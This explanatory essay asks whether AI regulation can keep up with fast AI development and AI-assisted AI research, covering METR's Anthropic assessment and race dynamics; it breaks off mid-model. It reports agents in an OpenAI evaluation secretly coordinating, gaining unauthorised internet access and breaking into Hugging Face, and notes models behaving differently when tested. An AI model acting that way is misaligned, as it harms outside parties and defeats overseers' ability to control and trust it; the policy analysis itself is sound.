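# Can AI regulation keep pace with faster development and with AI that helps to build AI?

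## What would it mean for regulation to keep pace with AI?

AI regulation is the body of laws, agency rules and official powers that govern how companies build, use and sell artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The handful of companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new models every few months and now rely on their existing models for much of the work of building the next ones. Legislatures, agencies and courts usually take years to act. How much that difference matters depends on what regulation has to achieve, which people who say the law is falling behind often don't specify.

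### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, studied what he calls the pacing problem long before the current AI models appeared. The problem is that technology changes faster than the law and the agencies that govern it (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). According to his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), technologies develop faster and faster, while legal institutions have, if anything, slowed down because legislatures deadlock, procedure delays agencies, and court cases drag on. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

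A chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from air pollution law. In 1990 the US Congress set a graduated series of duties for states whose air contained too much ozone, and based the steps on the ozone limit at the time. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit periodically. When the agency changed it in 1997, the steps no longer made sense, and much litigation followed. The problem arose because Congress had fixed the limit in one part of the statute and left it open to change in another, even though ozone itself had not changed. Privacy rules often go wrong in a similar way, because their drafters describe a technology as it exists at the time, and it soon changes.

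David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, firms and users have come to depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. This dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the two as, in a sense, the same. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's early stage, in which nobody knows what the law ought to forbid.

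Societies have controlled some technologies, which would have been impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's argument, divides the task into knowledge of the risk and the capacity to act on it, and examines where societies have had enough of each. New technologies often carry familiar kinds of risk. A new type of engine, for example, emits pollutants whose behaviour chemists already understand, so regulators can apply the kinds of rules they already have. Even then, they often act late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. Such delay is tolerable only where the damage builds up gradually and people can reverse it.

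Nuclear power and civil aviation are a different case. Experts find it hard to calculate the chance of a rare disaster in such complex systems, but a limited number of technically competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. According to the same article, societies have done worse with risks whose causes are newly identified, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI presents all three problems to some degree, although few organisations work at the frontier, which helps, as it does with nuclear power.

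Collingridge did not give up on control. Genus and Stirling list his remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. These are all steps to take before anyone fully knows the harm.

### The life of a frontier model

Product regulation usually imposes duties when a product reaches the market, but a regulator could step in at several points in a frontier model's life cycle.

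Development begins with training. The company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data. Further training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. At this stage, a regulator could inspect the data centre and demand notice of any run above a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

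Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. In an evaluation, the company measures what the model can do (write malicious software, for instance), how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A regulator could prescribe minimum tests, run its own, or require testing by an outside examiner. Advanced models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently in it, according to an article in the National Law Review, so a good result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

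The next step, internal deployment, happens out of public view. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. The internal system may differ from the version that customers later get. Companies often use "helpful-only" variants in-house, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system read private code, alter experimental code or start training runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as models that their makers used internally before release.

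A regulator could ask for a review before a company starts using a model internally, require regular reports, or place an embedded evaluator in the company, meaning an outside examiner with nearly as much access as an employee. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reports cover the model's capabilities, its uses, its safety measures, and how the company governs it.

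When a company releases a model, customers can use it through the company's servers or download it as a file. This is the natural point for a pre-deployment review, in which a government or outside body examines the model and may delay its release or attach conditions. Release also helps regulators, because users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors start to report what the model does. But a company cannot recall every copy of a model it has offered for download, so the review before release matters more for these models.

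Once a model is built, companies can repeatedly improve it through additional training and connect it to new tools. A regulator could require a new assessment after any material change, collect incident reports, or order the model's withdrawal. But someone has to decide which changes are material. That is harder for internal systems, which staff may modify continuously without version numbers or release dates. The company can then use the updated model to help develop its successor.

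### Three stages of AI research automation

Public debate tends to use the same terms for three different situations. In the first, AI assists researchers. People choose the question and design the experiment, and the model writes code, finds faults or summarises results. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026. That is compatible with this stage, because the share of code written by AI is little evidence of who decided what to try.

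In the second, AI does whole research tasks. On a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, a model "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person can meet this definition without understanding the work. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads at 26 percent. In an early demonstration, an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But reliability is uneven. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

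The third is recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same, and so on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that AI speeds up the research process that produces AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop may run through many agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, so it need not involve one program rewriting its own code. Its defining feature is that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. More AI participation in research does not by itself show that this is happening, and a highly autonomous version would also require that people give only limited direction.

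The definition of recursive self-improvement matters when interpreting what company leaders say. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that it "is starting to happen across the industry", referring to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The evidence supports his claim under that loose definition, but it does not yet show a sustained loop that runs with little human work.

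Progress does not have to accelerate when AI helps to build AI. Chan and colleagues discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and they express the condition for it using *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI already does all the research, each advance in software enlarges the automated workforce, but the next advance takes more labour because the easy ideas run out. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate. Above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

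Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The data behind the estimates are thin, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could be such a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues think that present productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

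For a regulator, the practical difference is what people still do. An engineer who uses an assistant can read the code and answer for it, while a supervisor who approves a finished project may have seen only its results. Under recursive self-improvement, the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one, but most existing frameworks assume that a person can observe, evaluate and intervene, according to the National Law Review article.

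### Four delays and three tests

Regulating AI involves four kinds of work, each of which takes time. An authority has to learn of a risk, write a rule, check whether companies comply, and enforce the rule against those that do not.

Regulators can be slow to learn of a problem because the company holds the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack. A regulator that depends on a developer's reports won't learn of an incident before the developer does.

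Writing a rule means legislation or agency procedure, with the delays that Marchant described. Checking compliance takes staff, access and technical skill, and the system may change between one inspection and the next. Enforcement can outlast the product in dispute: in the antitrust case against Microsoft, a US appeals court remarked in 2001 that it was judging conduct six years old. For a danger that no existing rule addresses, the delays add up:

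*response time = time to learn + time to write a rule + time to check + time to enforce*

Regulation arrives in time if this sum is shorter than the time from when the danger first appears to when it causes serious harm. The second term, often the longest, drops out if a suitable rule is already in force. Inspecting a model before it goes into use can also allow the steps measured by the first and third terms to happen before the danger appears. This gives three tests for whether regulation keeps pace.

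1. Coverage: do the rules apply to the activity that creates the risk? A duty that begins at release does not reach a model that so far works only inside the company.
2. Knowledge: does the regulator know enough about what the systems can do, how companies use them and what has gone wrong? Kwon and Casper describe a circular difficulty here, in that oversight requires information which only oversight could compel.
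3. Timing: can the regulator act before serious harm occurs? The answer depends on its legal powers and on the type of harm, since a late correction may suffice for damage that people can undo.

None of these tests requires the law to change whenever a new model appears. A statute can require companies to prevent particular harms and let them choose the technical means. The National Law Review article suggests harms such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment, gaining access to other systems without authorisation, or misleading the people who oversee it. Such a rule would still apply to later models. There is a precedent in finance, where a brokerage firm remains responsible for supervising its automated trading systems and must name the individuals who do so, so it cannot escape liability for a malfunctioning algorithm by blaming the software. A compute threshold becomes outdated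 sooner, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, but a legislature can let an agency adjust the number.

Durable wording shifts much of the work to the regulator, who must still judge whether a company's controls would hold in a system that nobody had seen when the law was passed. The regulator needs people and access to make that judgement, and both must be in place early. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A legislature that waited for proof before drafting such powers could be too late, even if it worked at record speed.

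## How fast is AI development, and how much of it is done by AI?

The speed of AI development determines how long regulators have to respond, but it is hard to measure. Progress has no natural unit, and companies do most frontier research in private. Outsiders have mostly relied on the test results of released models and on figures that companies chose to publish. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence.

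### The trend in released models

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. A simple average would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and developers do not run every model on every benchmark. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks.

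The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). The scores mean little by themselves, but analysts can compare how quickly they rise. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, checked four measures of capability for acceleration since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three, including the index. The best fit used two straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

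That acceleration began in 2024. By Epoch's later count, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year. Progress in released models has therefore been fast and fairly steady across the industry, with little sign that it sped up again in 2026.

METR's time horizon, another common measure, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The measure is less useful for the newest models because the best had already reached 16 hours by May 2026, when METR warned that values above that are unreliable with its current tasks.

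### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, records of how much code staff produced, and internal surveys. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, adds that they saw historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. Anthropic turned down a few requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

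By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it judged, from everything METR had seen, that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team did not fully agree. METR says it would have been reasonable to expect no marked acceleration, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and progress has depended on ever more computing power. A marked acceleration would therefore need remarkable growth in some other input.

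The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, called AECI. METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased models that were better than any the company had released. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

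METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this number. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how far apart the index places benchmarks of different difficulty. Suppose one model raises the success rate on an easy benchmark from 60 to 90 percent, and its successor raises the rate on a very hard one from 2 to 10 percent. Whether the second gain counts as larger depends on the distance between the two benchmarks on the scale, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Estimates near the ends of that range are unusual, however.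 According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also tried other statistical methods, sets of benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version gave an estimate of around two.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Rodriguez reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case 1.9 exaggerates how much faster the frontier is moving. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, so that comparing the two understates Anthropic's gains. The steady rise of Epoch's index fits the first explanation better, but that index contains no unreleased models.

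The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same number a different way. He pointed out that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in capability. If we allow for that jump, progress on the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast. Mowshowitz concedes that there is a good case for Ord's reading if we look only at public models. The unreleased models weaken that case because they continue the steeper line after Mythos. They are also the reason METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

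Two weaknesses affect all of these estimates. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make any later rate look impressive. The benchmarks also use only tasks whose answers a program or marking scheme can check, so they are weak evidence about open-ended work. The estimates could also be too low. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

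For lawmakers, the disagreement matters less than it may seem, because a timetable based on the pace of 2024 would be too slow under either estimate. If a statute takes two years to pass, the models it governs will have improved by as much as they used to in 3.8 years if development is 1.9 times as fast, or in 2.8 years if it is 1.4 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR reached this figure by ruling out or discounting other causes and then considering whether AI could plausibly explain the rest, not by running an experiment.

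It is confident that training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but that growth did not speed up, as it would have had to do to explain an acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. As Rodriguez summarises the argument, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, since the steeper trend began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

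The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR heard that AI accelerates research mainly by assisting people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

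Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, which employees answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

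METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and they were describing their own work, while METR wanted to know how fast the company's models improve. For example, suppose half of the time between an idea and a better model goes into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and AI does nothing to shorten the other half, which includes training runs and the wait for chips. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of the old time, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the pace would only double. The even split is hypothetical, but it shows that a 12-fold speedup in people's own work is compatible with METR's estimate for the company.

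Such surveys have other problems too. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic and criticised its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. In a study that began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 software developers, asked them to describe each task in advance, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This design works only if developers are willing to do some of their work without AI. METR later reported that wider adoption of AI had made productivity on individual tasks harder to measure.

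The volume of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that each researcher's total output has therefore plausibly more than doubled, but has not risen eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if his estimate is correct, it measures researchers' productivity, which can rise faster than the quality of the models.

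### What Anthropic's redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report but could not change the conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

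According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and some of the interviews, but they cannot work out how METR arrived at 80 percent or why it expects no major obstacle in the coming year. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Full publication might not have settled the main disagreements, but it would have let other experts join the discussion.

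Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. This may well be true, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks. The roadmap concern has some force as a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but a government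 could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had accelerated the company's research by less than a factor of 2, but the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference mattered because Anthropic had made an acceleration of 2 a trigger for stricter safeguards. In its review of the risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since acknowledged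 in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed it.

METR's assessment was also meant to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore cannot show whether safety research is speeding up along with the models.

### What companies report about automation

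AI companies also publish figures on how much of the research AI does. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of AI research that Claude leads at 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February. That is a large increase, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a person still oversees the work. If Claude leads mostly routine projects, the figure can rise quickly while people still make the most important discoveries. That would fit what METR heard about AI's limited role in the most important parts of training.

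In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can save a researcher a great deal of time, but it cannot run a research programme, and people still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's claim rests on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

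Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the more dramatic forecasts. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes much of the mess of real work. On real research tasks inside the companies, AI can complete only much shorter assignments than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. In September he had already judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be roughly flat.

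Naam's evidence does not directly refute METR's. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, and he measures how long a task AI can manage, while METR estimated how quickly benchmark scores rise. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on checkable problems while OpenAI's still need help with an afternoon of ordinary research. But his data do weaken forecasts that extrapolate from benchmark results to months of independent work. They also suggest that the share of research only people can do may shrink more slowly than benchmark scores rise.

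These measures cannot be compared across the industry because each company defines its own. Companies could instead all report perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower value is better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity takes fewer resources to compute than a large set of benchmark results, but it covers only the first stage of training, and a regulator would need to make sure that companies calculate it on the same text.

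### When would progress feed on itself?

METR's doubling came mostly from people working with AI, so it is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses the feedback behind recursive self-improvement in an idealised case where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from software alone.

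Let "software" mean how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all research done so far) doubles. The time for each doubling of software then follows in three steps.

1. If one doubling of cumulative effort yields *r* doublings of software, then a single doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). For *r* = 2 this factor is 1.41. A total of 100 units has to grow to 141 for the first doubling and to 200 for the next, so the first takes 41 new units and the second takes 59. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
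2. Twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. New effort therefore accumulates twice as fast during each doubling as during the previous one.
3. Time is the effort needed divided by the speed at which it accumulates. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

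| *r* | Time relative to previous doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If *r* is above 1, the rounds shorten so quickly that their total length stays finite. With *r* = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months. Infinitely many doublings are impossible, so *r* must fall or some other limit must apply before then. The model can show whether progress starts to accelerate, but it can't be used to predict where progress stops.

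The central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite, from 1.2 to 1.9, are all above 1, but they imply very different amounts of software improvement before the pace of progress rises tenfold. On the same chips, software would have to double about 7 times at *r* = 1.9, a roughly 130-fold improvement, and about 20 times at *r* = 1.2, a million-fold improvement. A constant *r* is much more plausible over 7 doublings than over 20. The estimates also describe past research by people, and automated researchers may have different strengths.

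METR's result does not establish the value of *r*, because it covers a period when people still did much of the work and Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing. Under those conditions, a better assistant can raise the pace of development once, and the pace then stays at the new level. To detect a feedback loop, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as the models improve. METR saw some evidence that growth rates had recently risen further, but one year of data after October 2025 is a short record for testing this.

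### Bottlenecks and forecasts

In the model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. This may not hold in practice, because researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, twice as many researchers have to share them, and many will wait for results. They can compensate in part by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but no one knows how well this would work at a large scale.

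Each doubling of software has to raise useful research effort by a factor of at least 2^(1/*r*), or the next doubling will take longer. That means an increase of at least 44 percent at *r* = 1.9 and at least 78 percent at *r* = 1.2. If the shortage of chips kept the increase to 40 percent, progress would slow down across the whole range of estimates, even with full automation.

Training also takes time. A run can last three months or more, so in the example with *r* = 2, the fourth doubling would already have to happen faster than a company can train a new model from scratch. Developers can improve a finished model more quickly with further training and better tools, but probably not without limit. Data could also be a constraint. A company can generate endless programming or mathematics problems and have a computer mark the answers, but there are far fewer clear examples of good judgement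 about which research to pursue. The limits can also ease. Companies are all buying more chips, which gives them more room for experiments than the mathematical model allows for.

METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times during the project as it learned new information. Anthropic redacted the details. Others had expected a slowdown by now. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, took up a sizable part of companies' spending on computation. If METR is right, Anthropic had not slowed down by October 2026.

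Published forecasts of full automation differ by years, and several of the earlier dates are based on the evidence described above. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection is based on a few months of data, and under Anthropic's definition, a person would still approve the work even if Claude led every project. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that target may slip.

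Some forecasters have shortened their timelines since METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said that he had been seriously wrong. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now regards the report as strong evidence that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build it within the next year at about one in three. These forecasters know the field well, but a doubled pace on well-specified tasks does not by itself support such short timelines. AI would also have to take over the open-ended parts of research and meet no bottleneck, and the public evidence on both points is weak.

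Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that no AI system can yet create the next one by itself, but that this could change soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay.

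## Why does competition lead companies to release AI before they understand it?

The speed described above is partly a choice, because each company decides how long to study a model before using or selling it. Competition pushes companies to shorten that study. Software vendors faced a similar decision decades earlier, and economics helps explain why so many released insecure products.

### The economics of insecure software

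Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) attributes insecure software at least as much to bad incentives as to technical failures. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote that a software product becomes more valuable as more people use it, that the first copy costs millions while further copies cost almost nothing, and that customers find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to leave one firm dominant, so a vendor may gain more by releasing a product early than by releasing a sound one. Anderson considered "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational policy in many such markets.

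A new platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson says this is why Windows 95 and 98 had weak security. Microsoft left security out to attract developers, and users bore the consequences.

Customers can't reliably reward a more careful vendor because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a used-car market contains 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software vendor that spends heavily on security can't easily charge for it, because a competitor can make the same claims about a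 worse product.

Vendors have even less reason to be careful when someone else pays for their failures. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

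More testing before release would help, but probably less than expected. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would require ten times as many hours.) A vendor that delays its product for another year of tests therefore loses a year of sales and still can't promise that the product is secure.

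By 2012, research on these incentives had begun to influence policy on cybercrime and vulnerable infrastructure, as Anderson, in *Security Economics*, recounts.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies also pay most of their costs before the first sale, although serving another customer takes far more computing power than copying a program. Lock-in is probably weaker because a business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a rival's, so a large customer base protects an AI company less than it protected Microsoft. But AI companies have a reason to hurry that ordinary software vendors lacked. If a model helps its developer build the next one, delaying its use also delays its successors. Sales also help pay for the chips those successors need.

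Hidden quality is a worse problem here than in Akerlof's market because the seller may not know the quality either. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

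Anthropic had a similar difficulty assessing whether its models could automate AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that such automation is becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments rely more on subjective judgement than it would like. A law against concealing known defects would do little in such cases. To settle the question, the company would have to do research that it might otherwise skip, and wait for the results.

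As with insecure software, people outside the company may bear most of the damage. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer first. Companies can release a model and fix it later, as they do with other products, only if the model stays on their own servers, and even then a fix can't undo a disaster.

### A model of the race

Anderson's argument concerns ordinary commercial losses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked what happens when competitors are racing to build the first very powerful AI and a failure could be a disaster for everyone.

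In their model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability.

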